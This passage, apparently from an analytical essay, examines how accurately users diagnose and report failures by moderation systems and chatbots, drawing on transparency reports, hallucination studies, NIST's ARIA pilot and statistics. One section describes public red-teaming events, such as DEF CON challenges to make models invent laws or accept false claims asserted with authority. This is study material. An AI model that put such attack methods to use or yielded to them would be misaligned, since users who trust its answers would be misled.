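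For the second half of 2025, large platforms in the European Union had to use a common reporting template. The European Commission said the template's categories would match those in the Digital Services Act's public database of moderation decisions, allowing people to check one against the other. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for eight platforms and found large mismatches in how many actions followed notices.

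| Actions that followed notices | Platform's own report | Public database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, users | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| YouTube, users | 418,761 | 210,933 |
| X, users | 388,095 | None |
| Snapchat, users | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| YouTube, trusted flaggers | 84 | 1 |

These are counts of actions, so an upheld rate can't be calculated from them without the number of notices. For Snapchat, the rate would also be almost 600 times higher if calculated from the database rather than the company's report. One trusted flagger interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues described a similar discrepancy, estimating that the database contained fewer than ten of the dozens of reports the organisation had sent.

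### The base rate

Even a reliable upheld rate depends on both users' skill and the *base rate*, the share of everything users see that breaks the rules. Suppose users see 10,000 outputs, 200 of which break the rules, and flag 30% of those and 1% of the rest. They file 60 correct reports and 98 false ones, so 38% of their reports are correct. If 1,000 of the outputs broke the rules and users flagged at the same rates, they would file 300 correct reports and 90 false ones, and 77% would be correct.

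| Violating outputs in 10,000 | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 200 | 60 | 98 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 77% |

Users in every row catch 30% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs. Their precision rises as violations make up a larger share of outputs, because there are more violations to find and fewer acceptable outputs to flag by mistake.

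The table's top row is plausible. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook as 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. But users probably flag far fewer than 1% of acceptable posts, so their reports of such content may be more accurate than the table suggests.

The odds that a report is right equal the odds that an output is violating multiplied by how many times more often users flag violating outputs than acceptable ones. In the example, that multiplier is 30 (30% divided by 1%). With this multiplier, 19% of reports would be upheld, as on Facebook, if 0.8% of the outputs users saw were violating, and 70% would be upheld, as on Jodel, if 7.2% were. A gap that large can therefore arise without any difference in the users, though the real base rates are unknown and the platforms also have different rules and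 moderators.

A platform can also lower the share of user reports it upholds by getting better at moderation. Social Media Today reports that 96.3% of the content TikTok removed for breaking its rules in the second half of 2025 was taken down before any user reported it. That leaves fewer violations for users to find, and probably harder ones. If TikTok's automatic systems improve again, users may be right less often even though they judge posts as they did before.

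### Malice and disagreement

Some people report posts that they know break no rule. Shim and Jhaver (2024), in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, mention political objections, coordinated takedown campaigns, and personal vendettas as reasons. They had 2,936 people in the United States flag posts through one of 54 versions of a reporting process, then asked how fair it seemed. Participants wanted platforms to protect people from false flags, but the experiment did not measure how many flags were false.

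*Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) examines 317 reports that the advocacy group Women, Action, and the Media received in November 2014. It describes "false flagging" campaigns meant to silence people who were themselves being harassed.

The share of reports that moderators uphold doesn't distinguish malice from honest disagreement. Moderators reject reports from users who sincerely think an insulting but permitted joke should come down, and they also reject unfounded reports from users who want to get a rival suspended. They may still uphold a malicious report if the rival did break a rule.

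Automated reports can drastically change accuracy figures. Automattic's *Tumblr Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024 lists 2,727 copyright notices, 52% of them valid. It separately counts 17,341 mass-produced notices about gambling spam, none of which led to a removal for copyright infringement. Including them would have cut the valid share to about 7%. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes a similar problem on its WordPress services, where one company, Enforcity, sent 838 AI-generated notices that Automattic could not act on. Many concerned material that the services did not host. Automattic suspects that such companies earn money for each notice they file, legitimate or not.

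Platforms usually guard against bad reports by looking at the reporter's record. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), an analysis of how the law affects advertising, platforms should stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Some of the Reddit moderators surveyed for *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) wanted the site to group related reports and give them information about reporters, to help them spot abuse sooner. Such measures work against people who file many bad reports but offer little help with someone who files only one.

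### Agreement with the platform's rules

An upheld rate arguably measures how well users predict a platform's policy, and is weak evidence of whether they are right. Kołos and colleagues gave three moderators from the site Wykop 134 tweets that another project had labelled harmful, and on average the moderators called only 40% of them offensive. The moderators agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.59). They lacked the context they normally see, which may explain part of the result, but Kołos and colleagues also attribute it to a difference between Wykop's policy and the other project's guidelines. A user who reported all of these tweets would have been right under the other project's guidelines but mostly wrong according to Wykop's moderators.

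Users sometimes report problems that the platform's policy barely covers. Meta's reports for the first half of 2025 count a notice as successful if it led to removal or restriction. But Meta often responds to misinformation by showing a post to fewer people, and did so nearly 9 million times on Facebook after fact-checks. It doesn't treat these posts as rule violations. A correct notice about a false post could therefore count as a failure even if Meta demoted the post. This may partly explain why trusted flaggers did so badly on misinformation, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

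Defamation claims pose a related problem because, as Automattic points out, they often blur the line between opinion and fact. Automattic also routinely resists demands that it thinks threaten free expression. A moderator may leave a post up because they decided it was true, decided it was opinion, or couldn't tell. All three lower the upheld rate equally.

One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms had answered notices citing specific laws by saying that the content "doesn't violate our terms of services". Such replies don't show whether the flagger was right about the law.

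Moderators also make mistakes by their own platform's standards. Meta estimates that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026, so roughly one in twelve was mistaken. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that people appealed internally during the DSA's first two years. People choose which decisions to appeal, so 30% overstates the general error rate. Wrongly rejected flags are harder to find because, as Shim and Jhaver note, platforms give people whose flags they reject few ways to appeal, if any.

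Moderators' decisions aren't always independent of user reports. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, found that the reasons recorded for removals included "high report count" and "removed with 10+ reports". When moderators remove a post because many people reported it, the removal isn't independent evidence that the reports were accurate.

If a platform's rule is clear and its moderators apply it consistently, the upheld rate still shows how often users can recognise a breach of that rule, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they can recognise a falsehood.

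### Reports from private conversations

The same base-rate problem applies to chatbots. When Potts and Sudhof re-ran old prompts on newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. If users flagged 30% of failures and 1% of good answers, 96% of their reports would be correct at a 41.7% failure rate and 77% at a 10% rate. A developer might attribute this drop in report accuracy to careless users, even though the cause is a better model.

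Users of moderation platforms can confirm each other's reports because many people can see the same public post and report it separately. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 pieces of content, an average of nearly two reports per piece. Usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so no other user can confirm that person's report.

A second independent report can make it much more likely that a flagged output is a real violation. In the example with 200 violating outputs in 10,000, a single user's report is right 38% of the time. If two users saw every output and judged independently, both would flag about 18 violating outputs (200 × 0.3 × 0.3) and only about one acceptable output (9,800 × 0.01 × 0.01). When both reported an output, they would be right about 95% of the time. Coordinated reports would not have this benefit because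 the second reporter is following the first. The benefit would also be smaller than calculated here if the users shared a misconception.

A chatbot developer has to get the second opinion from a reviewer instead. Several reviewers could judge each reported answer, as at Wykop, and look for similar complaints in other conversations. A moderator can often judge an insult from the post and the surrounding discussion, but someone reviewing the tenant's complaint would need the landlord's letter and time to search for the Act. Reviewers given only a rule book and the answer would probably reject some correct reports.

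Users give up some privacy when they send a conversation for review. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023), a study of reporting on encrypted messaging platforms, found that participants' choice of whom to report to depended heavily on who they thought would protect their privacy. Some trusted the platform's moderators more, while others expected moderators from their own community to act faster. A chatbot user can usually report only to the developer, and the tenant's conversation may contain a name, an address and details of a dispute with the landlord.

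Malicious reporting is probably less of a problem with chatbots, because a private answer has no human author to silence. Disagreement is likely to matter more, since users can give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they don't like. On a public platform, a person whose post was wrongly removed has a reason to complain, which can lead to a correction. Nobody will appeal on a chatbot's behalf, so without a review, the unfair thumbs-down stays in the data as a failure.

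## How user reports compare with expert failure categories

Researchers who study complaints about AI often have only the complaint. If someone writes that a chatbot "made up" a law, the researchers learn what the user suspected, but not whether the user was right.

### Complaints in app reviews

Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, searched for reports of hallucinations in 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, posted between January 2022 and December 2024. Keyword filters narrowed these to about 350,000 reviews that mentioned the AI, then to about 20,000 that also contained a phrase suggesting an error. Two researchers read 1,000 of the remaining reviews, found 350 that clearly reported a hallucination, and sorted them into seven types.

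| Type | Example complaint | Share of the 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual incorrectness | A travel guide called Paris the capital of England | 38% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant output | A story generator answered a request for a science-fiction plot with a list of farm animals | 25% |
| Fabricated information | A recipe app invented a spice called "solar-salt" | 15% |
| Logical inconsistency | A chatbot put an event on Saturday, then on Tuesday | Part of the remaining 22% |
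| Persona deviation | A professional assistant suddenly used slang and emojis | Part of the remaining 22% |
| Visual fabrication | An avatar had three hands | Part of the remaining 22% |
| Repetitive output | A chatbot typed "hello" endlessly | Part of the remaining 22% |

These shares depend partly on the search terms. The researchers grouped their error phrases under five headings, and four of the headings reappear as types in the final list: factual incorrectness ("wrong info"), nonsensical output ("gibberish"), fabrication ("made up") and logical inconsistency ("contradicts itself"). Listing more phrases for one type would probably have turned up more complaints of that type. The examples they give include no words for danger, offence or pressure to buy something, so a review about those problems could pass the filter only if it also contained an error phrase.

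The seven types are also the researchers' own. App reviewers described problems in their own words, so the 15% for fabrication doesn't show how many users would have picked "fabrication" from a list. The two researchers agreed well (kappa 0.78), but some of their examples could fit more than one type. They put a picture of a five-legged dog under fabricated information, although visual fabrication covers malformed images. They put a poem that repeated "cat" ten times under nonsensical output, although repetitive output seems to fit it better.

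The researchers also could not check the outputs. One reviewer complained of "completely wrong historical dates". The app may have made a mistake, the reviewer may have misremembered the correct dates, or the app may have accurately copied wrong dates from a history essay the reviewer asked it to summarize.

None of the types covers contradiction of a supplied document. If the tenant's chatbot had come from an app store, a review complaining about the £980 rent would probably have gone under factual incorrectness, along with errors that don't involve a source. We therefore can't infer from this gap how often apps misread documents. Massenon and colleagues also mention "Unwanted/Harmful Generation" as a possible category when describing their method, but it isn't among the final seven.

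The paper estimates that 1.75% of the 20,000 filtered reviews describe hallucinations. Only 1,000 of the reviews were read, and 350 of those described hallucinations. Dividing 350 by 20,000 gives 1.75%, which is correct only if none of the 19,000 unread reviews describe one. The paper says in one place that the 1,000 were a random sample, balanced by type of app, and in another that they were the reviews a scoring program had ranked highest. If they were random, the best estimate is 35%, or about 7,000 of the 20,000 reviews. If they were the top-ranked ones, 350 is only a minimum for the full set.

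The choice of sample may also exaggerate the link between hallucinations and dissatisfaction. Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI. But the scoring program favoured reviews with low ratings and negative language, so if it was used to select the sample, the selection itself produced some of that difference.

### Matching the categories

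Experts can classify failures more reliably when they have the whole conversation. Ren and colleagues classified failures this way in AuthenHallu, a collection of 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Of the 251 faulty answers, annotators labelled 157 as conflicting with facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with the earlier conversation.

These labels are uncertain. Three annotators with computing backgrounds independently labelled the first 200 conversations and agreed moderately on whether an answer contained an error (kappa 0.591). Only one annotator labelled the other 200. Ren and colleagues give no agreement figure for the type of error. They also left out toxic conversations, as well as most story and code requests, because creative content is hard to judge objectively.

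In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues started from reports of harm instead. They coded 499 incidents from two public databases by what had gone wrong and who had suffered. Their taxonomy has 14 *failure modes*, such as hallucination and malicious use, and 41 harms, such as toxic content and financial loss. An incident could have several failure modes and up to two harms, so the counts overlap.

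| Failure | App reviews (350 complaints) | AuthenHallu (251 faulty answers) | Public incidents (499) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about the world | Factual incorrectness, 38% | Fact-conflicting, 63% | Hallucination, 56 |
| Fabrication | Fabricated information, 15% | Part of fact-conflicting | Part of hallucination |
| Source contradiction | No counterpart | Part of input-conflicting, 34% | No separate type |
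| Self-contradiction | Logical inconsistency | Context-conflicting, 4% | No separate type |
| Nonsense, or an answer that misses the request | Nonsensical or irrelevant output, 25% | Misses count as input-conflicting | Failure to comply with contextual norms, 36 |
| Harmful content | No counterpart | Filtered out in advance | Toxic content, 48 |
| Manipulation | No counterpart | No counterpart | Coercion or manipulation, 4 |
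| Malicious use of AI by a person | No counterpart | No counterpart | Malicious use, 198 |

False or invented information makes up 53% of the complaints in the app reviews and 63% of the faulty answers in AuthenHallu. This partial similarity isn't evidence that users diagnose errors as experts do, because the complaints and the labels concern different outputs and researchers assigned the categories in both. Testing agreement would require a user's diagnosis and an expert's diagnosis of the same answer.

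Categories that seem to match can cover different things. One AuthenHallu user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model replied with a general description of the drug. The annotators labelled this a hallucination that conflicted with the user's input. An app reviewer would more likely call the answer irrelevant, and a safety specialist might approve of leaving out the recipe. Because the category includes answers like this one, the 34% figure can't be used to estimate how often models contradict a supplied document.

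Only the app reviews have a separate category for fabrication, and nobody could check the fabrications reported there. To compare users' reports of invented laws with either of the other collections, a developer would first have to reread the cases labelled fact-conflicting or hallucinations and separate the inventions from the ordinary mistakes.

Only the incident taxonomy covers harmful content and manipulation, and it records them as harms to people rather than faults in an answer. When a report lacked detail, Li and colleagues assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been a mistake. That assumption is reasonable for studying risk, but it makes the labels a weak standard for judging whether a user's complaint was correct.

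The four incidents of coercion or manipulation don't show that manipulation is rare, since people can't report what they haven't noticed. The databases also cover single events, so they would tend to miss gradual influence. The taxonomy has 95 incidents of political manipulation or interference, but these largely involved people spreading deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) rather than chatbots steering their users.

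Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Those people have no answer to rate, so user feedback would miss almost all malicious use, the most common failure mode. Li and colleagues caution that the databases are also biased, since sensational and easily understood incidents such as deepfakes may attract more reports.

Experts may also assign blame differently from users. In several incidents, people presented AI-generated falsehoods in court. Li and colleagues coded these as both hallucination and "improper use", the latter because the person who submitted the material had failed to check it. A lawyer who reported only that a chatbot had invented a case would correctly identify the hallucination but omit the improper use.

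### Testers and annotators on the same applications

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST, the US standards institute, collected judgements from users and annotators on the same AI applications. The report covers seven applications from five organisations. In field testing, people used the applications for everyday tasks and then filled in questionnaires. Annotators separately labelled the conversations.

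NIST published example results for three applications. One planned trips, one discussed television series without giving away the plot, and one planned meals around dietary needs. NIST converted the answers to a 0-to-10 scale, where higher scores mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. The last two columns of the table compare the questions that were closest in meaning.

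| Application | Testers, overall | Annotators, overall | Testers: it gave me prohibited content | Annotators: it broke a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 1.67 | 3.06 | 3.33 | 3.42 |
| B, television | 5.00 | 3.58 | 0.00 | 3.26 |
| C, meals | 2.03 | 3.56 | 3.33 | 2.50 |

The annotators saw more risk than the testers did in the travel and meal applications, and less in the television one. The two groups answered different questions. Testers rated whether the information was helpful, easy to understand, complete and satisfying, among other things, while annotators judged whether it was current and relevant and whether the application had broken a rule. Satisfaction with an answer doesn't depend only on whether it breaks a rule, so these differences don't show that testers missed problems in the first two applications or raised false alarms in the third.

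Testers of the television application, for example, gave it 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, but 0.00 for revealing spoilers. Their high overall score therefore reflected dissatisfaction with its usefulness, and they may have been right that the application told them too little.

The paired questions for annotators and testers also differ. NIST's guardrails barred an application from revealing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Annotators could mark either as a violation, but the questionnaire asked television testers only whether they had seen spoilers. If the application refused to discuss harmless plot details, an annotator would record a broken guardrail, while a tester who noticed the same failure would record an unhelpful answer.

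For the travel application, the testers' score of 3.33 and the annotators' score of 3.42 may not mean the same thing. Testers chose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If these are spaced evenly from 0 to 10, their values are 0, 3.33, 6.67 and 10. NIST used medians for field testing, so a score of 3.33 suggests that the typical tester disagreed that the application had given false travel information. The annotators' score combines judgements of whether a violation had occurred. The two scores could therefore be similar even if testers mostly saw no problem and annotators saw one in a substantial minority of conversations.

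The pilot was also small. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) analyse the same three cases and report questionnaires from only 19 field testers. The researchers don't estimate the uncertainty in the scores, and they warn against ranking the applications by score. The testers' and annotators' scores diverged, but three cases are too few to show that users generally see less risk than experts.

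The gap between annotators' and field testers' scores was largest for the meal planner, but the scores came from different kinds of test. Annotators gave it 6.30 after an engineer ran scripted questions, while field testers gave it 2.03 after ordinary use. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the field testers may have missed problems the annotators spotted, the model may have handled the scripted questions unusually badly, or those questions may not have resembled real use. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

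To find out who was right, researchers would need to ask testers and annotators the same question about the same answer, then check both judgments against independent evidence. For the meal planner, they could check every recipe for ingredients the user had ruled out. NIST plans to align its questionnaires and annotation questions more closely, and in September 2026 it published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

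Annotators would still sometimes be unable to answer. Across the whole pilot, four annotators made 964 judgements of whether an application had broken a guardrail. They said yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. The other 223 judgements have no result because the annotator had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question, and NIST doesn't separate those answers. So between 12% (111 of 964) and 35% (334 of 964) of the judgements were left undecided.

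Discarding undecided cases would make the experts look more certain than they were, and would probably remove many of the cases that users find hard. NIST also lists 267 "calibrated" judgements, none of them undecided. Annotators found a violation in 18% of these, compared with 29% of the decided judgements in the larger set. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the difference doesn't show that calibration made annotators more lenient.

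A standard questionnaire would make users' answers easier to compare across applications, but would not show whether those answers were right. For *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) asked 193 people without professional AI experience to rate chatbot output on five aspects of reliability. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average ratings were 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for the verifiability of sources and 0.09 for honest presentation. Participants evidently distinguished between some weaknesses, although their ratings were correlated. The researchers did not check the output for errors, and they state that the scale measures only perceived reliability.

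### Claimed failures in public red teaming

In public *red-teaming* events, people deliberately try to make AI systems fail. They submit outputs that they believe are failures, and graders accept or reject each submission. The share accepted is like the upheld rate on a social media platform, except that participants are looking for failures and often competing for a prize.

At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. The slides give the rate as 45.39%, which would be correct if graders had assessed only about 5,950 submissions. Either way, graders rejected more than half of the submissions that participants thought were successful.

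The three winners did much better, with 58 of their 72 submissions accepted (81%). They may have been better at recognising failures, or at producing obvious ones. Ranking by points favours people whose submissions happened to succeed, so their rate overstates what practice alone would achieve.

Participants chose from 21 challenges, each of which specified the failure they had to produce. One required the model to claim that an invented landmark exists, which is clearly fabrication. Another required a US law that does not exist or a false description of a real one, so an accepted submission could be a fabrication or an ordinary factual error. A third required a contradiction obvious enough for an independent person to understand. No challenge required the model to contradict a document it had been given.

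A red teamer starts with a type of failure and tries to produce an example, whereas an ordinary user starts with a strange answer and has to work out what is wrong with it. The acceptance rate for red teamers' submissions therefore shows how often they met a stated standard, not how often they would have chosen the right category unaided. A rejected submission could still contain a real failure of another type.

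ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that participants found it hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them state inaccuracies. If so, the greater frequency of inaccuracies would tend to raise acceptance rates for factual challenges, even if participants judged every type of failure equally well. The models date from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to how often people can make current systems fail.

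According to the summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the event's final report found that participants who spoke with authority could get the model to agree with something false, and that ordinary users might do this by accident. Such users would be unlikely to report the error, since the model's answer would match what they already believed.

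The next year's event set a stricter standard. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that participants had to write reports showing a flaw in a model. The model's developer accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts were available to help settle disputes. *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of the event, describes a security engineer who at first submitted single prompts that had produced harmful answers. One harmful answer was not enough to demonstrate a systematic flaw. After talking to the judges, the engineer gathered better evidence and won several $500 prizes.

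The judges also changed their criteria twice on the first day, partly in response to submissions like these. An acceptance rate from such an event depends on whether people recognised a failure, but also on when they submitted and how much help they had. A user who reports one bad answer from a chatbot would usually fail the stricter standard, even if they diagnosed the problem perfectly.

*STAR* (2024), a study of red-teaming methods, distinguishes conversations that broke any rule from those that broke the rule the red teamer targeted. When red teamers belonged to the social group that their attack concerned, 41% of their conversations broke some rule and 26% broke the targeted one. For other red teamers, the figures were 35% and 29%. Among conversations that broke any rule, between 63% and 83% therefore broke the targeted one. These figures measure how often attacks succeeded, not how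 accurately red teamers judged what went wrong, because a red teamer could know that an attack had failed.

The annotators' backgrounds also influenced the results. In the same study, annotators from the affected group judged that 50% of the hate-speech conversations broke the rule, compared with 40% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

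Later events have produced large collections of failures, but their headline totals don't measure how accurate participants' claims were. In Singapore in November 2024, cultural and language experts from nine Asian countries tested four models for bias. Participants flagged failures while annotators at another site checked them, according to the University of Tokyo's *Singapore Report* (2024). *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, by IMDA, the government agency that organised the event, reports more than 1,000 successful prompts. Without the number of prompts that participants flagged, we can't calculate what share the annotators accepted, and these participants were not lay users.

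*Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026) reports that 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks in the 2026 African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge. The organisers' final collection includes work by 307 of the participants (96%). This percentage doesn't measure the share of attacks accepted, since participants count even if only one of their attacks was accepted.

### Correcting the counts

If researchers know how often users confuse two types of failure, they can correct the total for each type without rechecking every report. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 reports of false statements, and every statement is in fact either a fabrication or a contradiction of a source. Users say that the chatbot "made up" something in 52% of the reports. Suppose also that an earlier study found that users say this about 70% of fabrications and 40% of contradictions.

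Let *p* be the true share of fabrications among the reported failures. The fabrications contribute 0.70*p* to the share of "made up" reports and the contradictions contribute 0.40(1 − *p*), so:

0.70*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.52

*p* = (0.52 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.40

Users said the chatbot had made something up in 52% of 1,000 failure reports, but only 40% of the failures were fabrications. Users described 280 of the 400 fabrications as made up, but also 240 of the 600 contradictions.

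If users say "made up" about 55% of fabrications and 45% of contradictions instead, the same reports give a very different answer:

*p* = (0.52 − 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.70

Now 70% of the failures are fabrications. The developer would change priorities completely, although not one report has changed.

The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 reports, the observed 52% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000). The developer divides this by the difference between the two rates to get the standard error of the corrected share. The closer the two rates are, the less informative users' words are about the type of failure, and the larger this error is.

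| "Made up" said of fabrications | "Made up" said of contradictions | Corrected share of fabrications | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 40% | 5.3 | 30% to 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 7.9 | 45% to 75% |
| 55% | 45% | 70% | 15.8 | 39% to 101% |
| 53% | 48% | 80% | 31.6 | 18% to 142% |

A share can't exceed 100%, so for the last two rows the data can't rule out shares up to that limit. If the two rates were equal, users would say "made up" equally often whatever the mixture of failures, so no number of reports could reveal that mixture.

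The table also assumes that the developer knows the two rates exactly. In practice, the developer would estimate them from a sample of failures that experts had checked. With 100 fabrications and 100 contradictions in that sample, the standard error would rise from 5 to 13 points for rates of 70% and 40%, and from 16 to 41 points for rates of 55% and 45%. Even with unlimited user reports, the standard errors would fall only to about 12 and 38 points, because most of the uncertainty would come from the expert sample.

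A developer with experts available might do better to have them check a random sample of 200 of the new reports and count the fabrications. If the true share were 40%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. The correction is more useful when a developer can measure the two rates once, in a large study, and apply them to many later batches of reports. But the rates might change when the developer rewords the feedback form, attracts different users or releases a model whose fabrications are harder to recognise.

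The correction can sometimes show that the rates no longer apply. If users said "made up" in only 35% of a later batch of reports, rates of 70% and 40% would give an estimated share of −17%. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly below zero, but with 1,000 reports this result would be strong evidence that users' habits had changed or that the batch contained other kinds of failure.

Real complaints involve more than two types of failure, so the developer needs a full confusion matrix, and the estimates become unstable whenever users describe two types in nearly the same way. The matrix also needs a row for reports of answers that were actually correct. At DEF CON, graders rejected more than half of the submissions, so treating every claim as a real failure could be a serious mistake.

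The app reviews can't supply these rates, so researchers would have to measure them among lay users. Reviewers used the phrase "made up" 70 times in the 350 hallucination reports, but Massenon and colleagues classed only about 50 of the reports as fabricated information. Some reviewers may have used the phrase twice, and others may have applied it to errors that the researchers classed differently. Without the AI outputs, nobody can tell how many reviewers were right.

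Even a perfect correction describes only the failures that users report. Suppose users report 10% of fabrications and 20% of contradictions, and the corrected figures for 1,000 reports are 400 fabrications and 600 contradictions. The chatbot must have produced about 4,000 fabrications and 3,000 contradictions. Fabrications are therefore 40% of the reported failures but 57% of all failures. To estimate the share among all failures, the developer also needs to know how many failures of each type go unreported, which requires experts to check a random sample of answers that nobody complained about.
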